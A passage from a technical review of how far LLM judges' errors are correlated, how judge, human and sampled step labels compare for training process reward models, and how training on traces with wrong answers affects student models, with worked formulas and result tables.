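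If each model accepts 20% of false claims and $\rho$ is 0.36, both accept the same 9.8% of false claims. Lowering $\rho$ to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. Lowering each model's error rate to 15% while keeping $\rho$ at 0.36 reduces it to 6.8%. A more accurate checker can therefore reduce shared errors more than a less similar one.

Gorbett and colleagues found much the same with 15 open-weight models on five datasets. They trained simple classifiers to read a verdict on each claim from a model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families instead of the same one lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, this share was slightly higher for pairs from different families than for pairs from the same one. Two models disagreed on only about 40% of the claims that the more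 accurate one got wrong.

Checking for contradictions can reveal some shared errors without reference labels. If two models both accept that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72, they must share an error. But if both accept only the false statement, their answers are consistent and the check misses the error.

Stronger models may not be better at catching each other's mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses in 400 pairs from RewardBench, a test with reference labels. The three were 91% to 93% accurate, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. If two judges with this correlation are each wrong on 8% of pairs, both are wrong on 4.8%, so the second would catch about 40% of the first one's mistakes, compared with 92% if their errors were independent.

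Faulty reference labels could explain part of that correlation. Suppose two judges are truly 95% accurate and err independently, but 3% of the reference labels are wrong. Both judges will usually be marked wrong on those items, so their errors will appear to have a correlation of 0.33. Hossain and colleagues found that random label errors hardly changed the correlation among weaker judges, but those judges make so many mistakes of their own that a few bad labels have little effect. Language models also helped label parts of the newer RewardBench that Hossain and colleagues used. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used the older version for that reason.

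Strong judges may differ more on tasks that leave more room for interpretation. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) had models check whether long pieces of work met lists of requirements. The errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. GPT-5.4 was often too strict on the coding tasks and treated optional conditions as required.

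This is evidence against the idea that all strong models fail alike, but low overlap doesn't mean their errors are independent. If overlap means the number of items both judges got wrong divided by the number at least one got wrong, independent judges with 20% error rates would overlap by 11%, and those with 30% error rates by 18%.

### Effective votes

Adding more judges helps less as their errors become more correlated. If every judge's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and every pair of judges has the same error correlation $\rho$, the average error of $n$ judges has variance

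$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl(1+(n-1)\rho\bigr).$$

The average of $m$ independent judges would have variance $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that would carry the same information, or the *effective votes*:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

Kohli tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 RewardBench items and found an average $\rho$ of 0.44. The panel therefore had $9/(1+8\times0.44)$, or 1.99, effective votes. Adding more such judges could not raise this number above $1/\rho$, or about 2.3.

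He found 2.18 effective votes on a test called MNLI, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Asking the judges to reason step by step reduced this to 1.94.

On MNLI, the correlations between pairs of judges ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. Kohli put their average into the formula, which assumes that all pairs are equally correlated. A method without this assumption gave almost the same answer, 2.16.

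The average correlation between judges' votes can still mislead when a few judges share a weakness. Hossain and colleagues altered reference labels to create a case where judges with a strong bias towards one position failed together. Across their ten judges, the average correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the number of effective votes rose from 3.4 to 6.0. But decisions backed by at least 75% of the judges became less reliable, with only 79% correct.

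Repeated answers from one model carry even less independent information. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 open-weight models for rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities and collected about 350 answers per question from each. They split the variation in error into a part common to all of a model's answers to a question and a part that changed from one answer to the next. The common part made up 90.6% of the total for the median model, so thirty of its answers to a question were equivalent to $30/(1+29\times0.906) \approx 1.10$ independent ones.

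Averaging thirty answers reduced the median model's error by only 1.7%. Letting the copies read and respond to one another's answers made them agree far more but did not reduce the error they shared. The models were fairly small and had extended reasoning turned off, and stronger models' answers might vary in more useful ways. Still, the result is a reason for caution about filters such as the one in *Self-Verified Distillation*, which requires a solution to pass repeated checks by the same model.

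### What majority voting adds

In the Colombian law study, a majority vote of all 15 models scored 0.843. The best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905, but the vote beat 11 of the 15 models, and the average model scored about 0.75. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting does not help because the models fail together. That conclusion is too strong, because a developer who doesn't know which model is best would do better to use the vote than to pick a model at random.

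Manrique and colleagues also point out that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Fifteen models guessing at random among four options would include the right answer $1-0.75^{15}$, or 98.7%, of the time, so the figure is almost no evidence for their suggestion that the group "knows" the answer even when the vote misses it.

Kohli's panel had a similar problem. On RewardBench, the panel was right on 92.7% of items, while its best member was right on 95.5%. On MNLI, the two were practically tied. Weighting each judge's vote by its accuracy raised the panel's MNLI score by 0.2 points and left its RewardBench score unchanged.

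Results from Hossain and colleagues on the same 400 pairs show why effective votes alone are a poor guide to choosing a panel.

| Panel | Average accuracy of a judge | Error correlation | Effective votes | Majority correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.77 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier and five small models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

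The three frontier models had the fewest effective votes but the best majority decisions. Adding weaker judges made the errors more independent but also more frequent. On a set of safety comparisons where the frontier models were only slightly better than the small ones, the mixed panel did best, with 71.3% against 68.0% for the three frontier models. Mixing therefore seems most useful when the judges are about equally accurate.

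With a few hundred expert labels, a developer can find the most accurate judge and check whether a panel's vote improves on it. Without reference labels, the developer can't tell which judge is best, but using the panel's vote at least protects against choosing a bad one.

### Label accuracy depends on who wrote the answer

A judge's accuracy varies with the model whose answers it is checking, though developers often report a single figure. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, had eight models answer questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, and then had each model judge the answers of the other seven without seeing the answer key.

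Claude Sonnet 5 was 84% accurate when judging GPT-5.5's answers, and GPT-5.5 was 89% accurate when judging those of Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model. The similarity is misleading because GPT-5.5 had answered 80.5% of the questions correctly. A judge that accepted all of its answers would therefore have been 80.5% accurate, only slightly less than Claude Sonnet 5.

Choi and colleagues also found that using a judge to estimate a model's accuracy rarely saves human work, once the work of measuring the judge's own error rates is counted. Even under favourable assumptions, only 6 of the 56 pairings of judge and model needed fewer human labels than having people check a random sample of answers. GPT-5.5 judging Llama-3.1-8B needed about 30% fewer labels, while Claude Sonnet 5 judging GPT-5.5 needed four times as many.

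To know how many bad answers a judge will let into a training set, we need both the share of correct answers it accepts, $s$, and the share of wrong answers it accepts, $\alpha$. If the author model is right with probability $\theta$, the share of wrong answers among those accepted is

$$\frac{(1-\theta)\,\alpha}{\theta s+(1-\theta)\,\alpha}.$$

On a harder test with images, GPT-5.5 accepted 84.4% of correct answers and 40.2% of wrong ones. If these rates held for every author, about 24% of the accepted answers would be wrong for an author that is right 60% of the time, and about 53% for one that is right 30% of the time. A developer who pools solutions from several teachers could therefore get much cleaner data from one than from another, even though the same judge filtered both.

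In practice, $\alpha$ also varies with the model that wrote the answer, because a judge is more likely to accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself. Kim and colleagues tested this by using one model's answers as the key for grading the others. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. Some judges overrated models from their own company even more. Judges also underrated models more accurate than themselves, because they marked right answers wrong on questions they had missed.

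Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar effect when judges marked written answers as right or wrong using only their own knowledge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B to be correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, scored against an answer key, Llama-3.1-70B got 51% right and Qwen2.5-7B got 41%.

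Across nine judges and 39 models, judges gave higher scores to models whose answers resembled their own. More accurate models tend to resemble a good judge and also deserve higher scores, so Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. The correlation between similarity and score remained, at 0.35 to 0.65 depending on the judge. They call this a bias towards similar models, but it can arise without favouritism, because a judge that makes the same mistake as another model will mark that model's wrong answer as correct.

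### Separating bias from quality

A judge may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore measures self-preference as the amount by which a judge's score for its own answer exceeds a reference judgement of that answer's quality.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that this kind of correction is not enough. A model tends to write wrong answers to questions that are hard for it, and answers to those questions are also hard for it to judge. It may then vote for its own wrong answer because it is uncertain, not because it wrote the answer.

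One test for self-preference replaces the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and keeps the competing better answer the same. If the judge votes for the other model's wrong answer as often as its own, authorship made no difference. On average, this comparison accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods measured, and about half of the earlier results were no longer statistically significant.

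Some bias remained on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests, where Gemma-2-9B gave its own inferior answers 43.5% of the vote on average, 22.9 points more than it gave to other models' inferior answers. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the difference was close to zero for the three smallest models but rose to 4.9 points at 7 billion parameters and 11.9 at 32 billion. The reference judgements came from other language models, so these figures are less reliable than those for tasks with a known answer.

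Telling a judge who wrote an answer can itself create a bias. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, used a task without right answers and found no self-preference when the judges didn't know the source. Labeling a choice as the judge's own raised its score, and labeling it as another's lowered it, whether or not the label was true. Developers can easily avoid this bias by removing authorship from the prompt, but shared false beliefs will still affect the verdict.

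### What disagreement is good for

Disagreement between models is a useful warning that an answer may be wrong, though agreement doesn't prove that it is correct. All nine of Kohli's judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 MNLI items, and 90.9% of those answers were correct. When at least one judge disagreed, the majority answer was correct only 63.1% of the time.

Disagreement doesn't always mean a model has made a mistake. Kohli's judges tended to disagree on the same items as human annotators, though the correlation was only about 0.3. Some of these items are ambiguous, and a more accurate model would not resolve the disagreement over them.

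Obtaining the warning can also take little computation. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026), a second model reads the first one's answer, and the researchers calculate a score from the probabilities it assigns, without asking it to write a verdict. They estimate that this takes a tenth to a hundredth of the computation needed for a written judgement.

Developers can use disagreement to decide which items experts should see, but they shouldn't treat the remaining items as correct. In Kohli's data, the 681 disputed items contained about 251 of the panel's 280 errors. The other 29 were in the unanimous items, and experts who reviewed only disputes would have missed them.

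## Training a checker on step labels from people, models and sampling

Researchers can also compare annotators by training the same model on each one's labels and testing the resulting models. They have done this with *process reward models*, or checkers, which score each step of a solution. A checker can pick the best of several solutions, guide a search for one, or reward good steps during reinforcement learning.

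To build a checker, developers often take a language model and replace the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single number at the end of each step. This number, $q$, estimates the probability that the step is correct. With a label $y$ of 1 for a correct step and 0 for a wrong one, the checker minimises

$$-\bigl[y\log q+(1-y)\log(1-q)\bigr].$$

Suppose a step is correct and the checker gives it a $q$ of 0.9. The loss is 0.11 if the label is right and 2.30 if it is wrong. Training on the wrong label pushes the checker towards the wrong verdict.

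### Three sources of step labels

The first source of step labels is people, as in PRM800K, a public dataset of about 800,000 human labels on steps in solutions to competition mathematics problems. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* that the dataset's annotators stopped at the first error in each solution, so the later steps have no labels.

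A judge can do the same job. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, prompts a judge to analyse a solution paragraph by paragraph, recalculate where necessary, and stop at the first error.

Sampling labels a step without anyone reading it. A model called the completer continues the solution from that step several times, and a program compares the final answers with the reference answer. The step's score is the share of continuations that reach the right answer. Developers can train on this share directly (a soft label) or convert it to "correct" or "wrong" (a hard label). *Math-Shepherd* (2023), an early paper on this method, reports that its labels correlate strongly with human ones.

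### How sampling mislabels steps

The double-counting trace from the course problem shows how a false step can get a high score by leading to the right answer. After counting the three programmes with both Algebra and Geometry, the trace counts them again as "English, Algebra and another mathematics course". A completer that continues in the same way will count them a third time for Geometry and reach 9, the right answer.

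In the other trace, the step is to count the programmes with Algebra but not Geometry, which is correct. But if the completer keeps calculating the number of ways to choose two courses from three as 6 instead of 3, its continuations end at the wrong answer, 15, and the step gets a score of 0.

Zhang and colleagues sampled eight continuations per step and labelled a step correct if at least one reached the right answer. If each continuation succeeds with probability $r$, the step passes with probability

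$$1-(1-r)^8.$$

If the completer recovers from a false step only 10% of the time, the step still passes 57% of the time. If a problem is so hard that the completer succeeds from a true step only 5% of the time, that step fails 66% of the time. Requiring more than one success would stop some false steps but fail more true ones. When Zhang and colleagues tried this, the checkers got worse each time the threshold was raised.

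Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, compared sampled labels with the human labels in PRM800K. Across seven completers, the sampled labels were 61% to 67% accurate. The largest completer, with 32 billion parameters, reached 63%, while one with 1.5 billion reached 67%. A stronger completer marks fewer correct steps as wrong, but it can also recover from more wrong steps and so mark them as correct. A better model therefore doesn't necessarily give better labels.

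### The Qwen comparison

Zhang and colleagues trained checkers with 7 billion parameters on each kind of label. They used the same 860,000 solutions for the sampling labels and the model labels, which came from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general-purpose model. For human labels, they used about 264,000 examples from PRM800K.

They tested the checkers on ProcessBench, a collection of 3,400 solutions in which people have marked the first error. A checker has to find that step or report that there is no error. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions, $a$, and on correct ones, $b$:

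$$F_1=\frac{2ab}{a+b}.$$

The table shows F1 scores on the four parts of ProcessBench, which range from school problems (GSM8K) to Olympiad problems (OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH). A checker that accepts everything scores 0.

| Source of labels | Examples | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Judge | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
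| People | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

The checker trained on sampled labels was the best on school problems and the worst on hard ones. On OlympiadBench, it accepted only 41.3% of the correct solutions, compared with 97.1% for the checker trained on judge labels. We would expect this if the completer often failed to finish hard problems and so gave correct steps a score of 0. But the checker trained on judge labels found the first error in only 24.7% of the flawed OlympiadBench solutions, compared with 35.7% for the one trained on human labels.

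Sampling and judging labelled the same solutions, so the difference between their results mostly reflects the labelling method. PRM800K, which people labelled, contains different solutions, and these could account for some of its ten-point lead over the judge labels. Better coverage of hard problems is an unlikely explanation because PRM800K draws all its problems from MATH and its checker also did best on the two Olympiad sets.

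The judge also did better than any of these checkers when it examined the ProcessBench solutions itself, with an F1 of 61.2. The checker trained on its labels scored almost 15 points lower. A checker's low score can therefore reflect what a small model failed to learn as well as faults in the labels. The checker's advantage is that it is about a tenth of the judge's size and doesn't have to write an analysis.

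This design measures how useful a whole set of labels is for training, which is what a developer choosing a labelling method most needs to know. It doesn't show which labels are wrong, so someone has to inspect them. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) did this and corrected 46 of 450 step labels. Overall agreement can also hide low agreement on some kinds of step. In *PRO-Step* (2026), human labels matched a judge's on 84% of steps, but a separate audit found a kappa of only 0.12 on intermediate reasoning steps.

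### Picking the best of eight solutions

The ranking reversed when Zhang and colleagues used the checkers to choose among solutions. A Qwen model wrote eight solutions to each problem in seven benchmarks, and each checker picked the one with the highest product of step scores. The checker trained on sampled labels picked a correct answer 65.9% of the time, compared with 65.3% for the one trained on judge labels and 64.9% for the one trained on human labels.

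Zhang and colleagues explain this by noting that the test counts only final answers and that models often reach right answers by wrong reasoning, especially on hard problems. In the course problem, a checker that misses the double counting will pick the 9 and be marked correct, while one that detects it will give that trace a low score and may instead pick a trace with a wrong answer.

Sampled labels suit this test because they estimate the chance of reaching the right answer. Checkers trained on them chose better when the researchers used only the last step's score, which reflects the whole solution. The other checkers did better with the product or the minimum of the step scores.

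Results on solutions with right answers but wrong steps support this explanation. The checker trained on *Math-Shepherd*'s sampled labels found the error in an average of 3.8% of these cases, and the one trained on human labels found it in 38.2%.

However, the reversal is small. About two thirds of the one-point gap between sampled and human labels comes from one benchmark, Minerva Math. None of the three checkers beat a majority vote over the eight answers, which was right 66.2% of the time. The differences are much larger on ProcessBench, which directly tests whether a checker can find errors.

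### The consensus filter

Zhang and colleagues then combined the two automatic methods. Their *consensus filter* keeps a solution only if sampling and the judge agree on where the first error is, or that there is none. It kept about 40% of the 860,000 solutions. A checker trained on the kept solutions did much better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the sampled labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge labels.

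The filter reduces the amount of training data but not the labelling work, since both methods have to process every solution first. It also keeps any mistake that the two methods share. If the judge misses the double counting, its label will match the sampled one and the trace will stay in the training set.

The team applied the filter to 3 million examples, which left 1.5 million. Hard labels now worked clearly better than soft ones. The released checker with 7 billion parameters scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, and the one with 72 billion scored 78.3. The smaller one also beat the majority vote, with 67.6% right answers. These checkers were trained on far more filtered data than the one in the first test, so the improvement can't be due to the filter alone.

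Other developers have since used agreement between models to label individual steps. *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) used it to find the good steps in failed solutions, counting a step as correct only if both Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen's 7-billion-parameter checker accepted it. Training on these labels produced a better reasoning model than training on labels from either model alone.

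### Correcting sampled labels

Sampled labels can also be improved without a second annotator. Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *SCAN* that these labels were more reliable on questions that the completer usually solved from scratch, so they used the completer's success rate to select training examples.

They also divided each step's score by the completer's success rate on the whole question and capped the result at 1. If a completer solves a question 60% of the time from scratch and 60% of the time from a certain step, the step has done no visible harm, so its label becomes 1 instead of 0.6. They used these softer labels for the last two steps before the apparent error, because sampling tends to place an error slightly too late.

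Trained on 197,000 examples, their checker scored 59.1 on ProcessBench, against 56.5 for the one trained on PRM800K's human labels. The lead comes from easier problems: their checker scored 80.9 against 68.2 on GSM8K, but only 45.9 against 50.7 on OlympiadBench. It accepted just 47.8% of the correct OlympiadBench solutions, so it still raised many of the false alarms typical of sampled labels.

Xie and colleagues corrected the labels in two stages. First, a judge looked for continuations that reached the right answer by explicitly fixing the step being labeled, and the researchers stopped counting these as successes. Then they trained a checker, replaced the labels that differed strongly from its scores with those scores, and trained again. The F1 score rose from 30.4 to 44.3 after the first stage and to 57.4 after the second.

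In a test against human labels, the first stage raised label accuracy only from 66.5% to 69.3%. The checker's score still rose by 14 points, probably because the correction removed one consistent kind of mistake. Label accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how useful a set of labels is for training.

Gan and colleagues tried to get more out of a small number of human labels. They trained on 20% of PRM800K together with a larger set of solutions labelled only by outcome. For each step $t$, their checker estimates the probability $\alpha_t$ that a valid argument breaks and the probability $\beta_t$ that a broken one gets repaired. The probability that the argument is valid after that step is

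$$p_t=p_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t)+(1-p_{t-1})\beta_t.$$

If an error has lowered $p$ to 0.2 and the next step has a $\beta$ of 0.9 and an $\alpha$ of 0.05, $p$ rises to 0.91. Each value of $p$ depends on the previous one, so a label on the final state also trains the estimates for earlier steps. When used to guide a search for solutions, this checker did 5.6% better on average than Qwen's.

### Checkers and judges since 2025

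Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct is now an old model, and newer general-purpose models do much better on ProcessBench without special training. The table also includes the best result from *GPRM*, in which Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) planted errors in solutions and had a teacher model write analyses of them. Their checker reads the later steps before judging a step, so it can recognise a detour that turns out to be useful.

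| Model | Source of step labels | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the 2025 judge | None | 61.2 |
| GPRM, 14 billion parameters | Planted errors, teacher analyses and PRM800K | 75.8 |
| Qwen's checker, 72 billion parameters | Sampling and judge | 78.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | 79.3 |
| GPT-5.4-Instruct | None | 79.4 |
| TIPS, 4 billion parameters | None | 85.2 |
| o1-mini | None | 87.9 |

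*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method called TIPS. The model writes out its reasoning about a solution, labels every step, and says whether the whole solution is right. Training rewards only this verdict, but the step labels improve too, because checking the steps helps the model reach the right verdict. Training on just 3,200 solutions raised a small Qwen model's score from 60.3 to 85.2.

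The written reasoning is essential. In a test with a related model, training raised the F1 score by 13.9 points when the model reasoned first and by only 0.7 when it gave the labels directly. An older model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, got better at labeling steps early in training and then got worse, while its verdicts on whole solutions improved rapidly. Stopping training sooner reduced the decline. Gains were smaller on tasks with software tools, where failures often don't come from a single wrong step.

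Labelling solutions by their final answers would still mark the double-counting trace correct. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) tested how much such mislabelling affects another checker trained on outcomes. The researchers replaced up to 20% of the correct solutions with flawed ones still labelled correct, and the checker remained robust.

Oddly, o1-mini, a model from 2024, still has the highest score. Some of the differences between strong models may come from what they count as an error. ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it makes the solution invalid, so a stricter judge will lose points for flagging steps too early. *LeanPRM* (2026) suggests that this explains most of its checker's shortfall on ProcessBench, but doesn't test it.

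Their labels come from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. This avoids relying on a judge's opinion but introduces other mistakes. For example, one step correctly used the fact that $x-y$ divides $x^m-y^m$. Its translation named the library theorem in a form that Lean did not accept, so the step got the label "incorrect".

Most ProcessBench problems also have a single final answer, but proofs usually don't, so ordinary sampled labels can't be used and a good judge matters more. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had mathematical experts label 1,860 steps in solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, mostly to problems that ask for proofs. On finding the first error, Qwen's large checker scored 37.3, less than half its ProcessBench score. GPT-5 scored 69.7, and the judge from the 2025 experiment scored 16.4. The weaker models marked nearly every step as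 correct.

By May 2026, even a small model could catch most of these errors. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, ran GPT-5.4 mini eight times on each solution and counted a step as wrong if any run flagged it. This caught about 90% of the wrong steps. It also accumulated false alarms from all eight runs, but the researchers reduced these by having the model first rewrite each proof as short modules with stated premises and conclusions, and check each module separately.

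Judges like this would probably produce better training labels than Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct did, so the ten-point advantage of human labels in the 2025 experiment is a poor guide to the gap today. To measure the current gap, experts and a current judge would have to label the same solutions, which did not happen in the original experiment.

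## Experiments that train on traces known to be wrong

Better step labels help developers remove bad traces, which is worth doing only if bad traces harm the student. To measure the harm, researchers train students on traces known to be wrong and then test the students' final answers. Some researchers insert errors into correct traces, which lets them control the type of error, its position and how many traces contain one. Others collect traces in which a model reached a wrong answer on its own. These traces contain mistakes that teachers actually make, but the researchers don't control what else is in them.

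Planted errors can cut a student's accuracy by two thirds, yet students trained only on wrong-answer traces sometimes do better than students trained on correct human solutions.

### Planted errors in grade-school problems

Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, trained OLMo-2-1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters, on solutions to the grade-school word problems in GSM8K. To make the errors realistic, they first classified the errors in 601 wrong solutions that the model had written during a trial run. Six types covered 93.5% of the solutions. They then wrote a program that inserts each type of error into a correct solution.

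In one problem, two thirds of a class have brown eyes, and half of the students with brown eyes have black hair. Six students have both brown eyes and black hair. The correct solution doubles 6 to get 12 students with brown eyes, then multiplies by 3/2 to get a class of 18.

| Planted error | Altered working | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 × 2 = 12, then 12 × 3/2 = 18 | 18 |
| Wrong calculation | 6 × 2 = 10.41722, then 10.41722 × 3/2 = 15.626 | 15.626 |
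| Invented number | 8 × 2 = 16, then 16 × 3/2 = 24 | 24 |
| Extra step | 6 × 2 × 6 = 72, then 72 × 3/2 = 108 | 108 |
| Wrong operator | 6 × 2 = 12, then 12 × 3 × 2 = 72 | 72 |
| Wrong number from the problem or trace | 6 × 2 = 12, then 2 × 3/2 = 3 | 3 |
| Missing step | 6 × 2 = 12, then 12 × 3 = 36 | 36 |

To insert the invented number, the program changes the 6 to a random number, here 8, and recalculates 8 × 2 = 16. It then replaces each later 12 with 16 and recalculates 16 × 3/2 = 24. Every result is now wrong, although the method is still correct.

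The researchers planted errors in either the first or the last calculation. They tried three combinations of trace and final answer: both wrong, only the trace wrong, and only the answer wrong. The share of corrupted traces ran from 10% to 100% in steps of ten points. Six types, two positions, three combinations and ten levels make 360 configurations, and a training set without errors brings the total to 361.

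The main measure is the share of 1,319 test problems that a student solves in at least one of two attempts. This share was 43.61% after fine-tuning on correct traces and fell steadily as more traces were corrupted, to an average of 13.80% when all of them were. The untrained model solved 21.99% of the problems with a single attempt, so training on fully corrupted traces was worse on average than no training.

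All six types of error lowered accuracy. Accuracy fell most slowly with invented numbers, perhaps because a student model can learn a consistent mistake, such as multiplying where it should divide, but can't learn to predict a random number. Errors in the first calculation lowered accuracy more than errors in the last, as we would expect if the harm grows with the number of wrong results that follow.

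The most harmful combination was a correct trace with a wrong answer. A student that imitates such examples may reason correctly but then give a wrong number, which is marked incorrect. Part of the fall to 13.80% is therefore probably due to wrong final lines rather than worse reasoning. Wrong traces with right answers, which a filter that checks only answers would keep, did the least harm.

### Wrong answers from a stronger model

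Chandra and colleagues trained student models on traces from a teacher model, Gemma-2-27B-IT, without altering its errors. They used either only traces with wrong answers or only traces with right ones, and compared the results with training on human solutions. The table shows the accuracy of one student, Gemma-2-2B. MBPP is a set of short Python programming tasks.

| Task | Human solutions | Wrong-answer traces | Right-answer traces |
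|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 16.2% | 18.3% | 22.3% |
| GSM8K | 29% | 40% | 38% |
| MBPP | 22% | 26% | 29% |
| Countdown | none available | 16% | 36% |

The MATH figures are averages over five training runs, whose scores varied by less than a point, so it is unlikely to be chance that training on wrong-answer traces scored higher than training on human solutions. Each of the other figures is the best score reached during training. On GSM8K, the teacher made so few mistakes that each training set had only 594 examples, so the two-point lead of wrong-answer traces over right-answer ones is weak evidence of a real difference.

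The advantage over human solutions also depends on the student model. Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 53% of the MATH problems before training. Its best scores after training were 56% with human solutions, 53% with wrong-answer traces and 52% with right-answer traces.

Wrong-answer traces can help because many of them are mostly right. In one GSM8K problem, Chelsea divides 24 kilos of sugar equally among four bags, then one bag tears and loses half its sugar. A wrong trace correctly finds 6 kilos per bag, 3 kilos lost and 3 kilos left in the torn bag. In the last step it counts 3 kilos instead of 6 for each intact bag, and gets a total of 12 kilos instead of 21. A student trained on this trace learns to imitate three correct steps and one wrong one. The researchers read ten wrong-answer traces from each of two teachers and found only minor problems in six of Gemma's and seven of Qwen's.

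Mistakes matter more in Countdown, where the student has to combine a few numbers, using each once, to reach a target. For example, it can use 50, 42, 63 and 86 to reach 57 as (86 − 50) + 63 − 42. One wrong trace includes the step 63 − 6 = 57, although no 6 is available, and ends with an expression that equals 31.

On Countdown, Gemma-2-2B did more than twice as well when trained on right-answer traces as when trained on wrong-answer ones, and the other two students showed similar gaps. One likely reason is that the answer in Countdown is the equation itself, so a trace is unlikely to pass the check by luck. On MATH, several of Gemma's right-answer traces had wrong reasoning, so the two training sets differed less in quality than their names suggest. Gemma-2-2B still learned something about Countdown from wrong-answer traces. Before training, it had solved none of the problems without examples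 and 6% with four worked examples in its prompt.

### Weak teachers and very small training sets

The teacher does not have to be stronger than the student. In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025) used Qwen teachers that were smaller than their students but had learned through reinforcement learning to write long solutions. The table gives the students' average scores on four mathematics tests and GPQA, a science test.

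| Student and teacher sizes (parameters) | Untrained | Wrong answers only | All traces | Right answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion and 1.5 billion | 30.71% | 43.77% | 45.57% | 50.76% |
| 14 billion and 7 billion | 35.91% | 50.28% | 50.02% | 53.18% |
| 32 billion and 14 billion | 38.92% | 55.94% | 58.73% | 59.83% |

Training on wrong-answer traces raised every student model's average score by at least 13 points, and training on right-answer traces raised it further. The paper's text says the smallest student scored higher after training on wrong-answer traces alone than after training on the unfiltered set, but the paper's figures show the reverse.

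Some of the gain over the untrained students may have little to do with reasoning. The smallest student scored 14% on GPQA before training, below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer. The sets of right and wrong answers also differ in difficulty as well as correctness, because a teacher tends to get hard problems wrong.

In *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B on only 50 traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, a model that writes long solutions with frequent checks and changes of approach. They tested the trained model 64 times on each of 256 competition problems. It averaged 21.21% after training on traces with wrong answers and 19.29% after training on traces with right answers. A majority vote over the 64 attempts scored 33.59% in both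 cases.

Other sets of 50 right-answer traces of similar length gave between 19.4% and 21.2%, so the difference is within the range that the choice of examples produces and doesn't show that wrong answers are better. Fifty traces are too few to teach much mathematics. They seem to have changed how the student approached a problem, using knowledge it already had. Students with 7 and 14 billion parameters gained little or nothing from the same traces.

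A larger test gave a similar result. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on about 4,600 traces from QwQ. The model's average score on four mathematics tests rose from 56.7% to 66.3% when the traces ended in correct answers, and to 63.1% when they ended in wrong ones. Most of the gap comes from AIME 2024, a competition with only 30 problems, where the model trained on correct answers solved three more.

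### Results outside mathematics

Training on wrong-answer traces may even work better than training on right-answer ones when the test covers a different subject from the training data. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, trained five student models on mathematics traces from Qwen3-8B, using separate sets of right-answer and wrong-answer traces of equal size. Qwen2.5-7B scored about 53.5% in mathematics after training on either set. On three tests of general knowledge and reasoning, it averaged 66.2% after training on wrong answers and 51.4% after training on right ones. Across the five students, scores on these tests averaged 12 points higher after training on wrong answers than on right ones.

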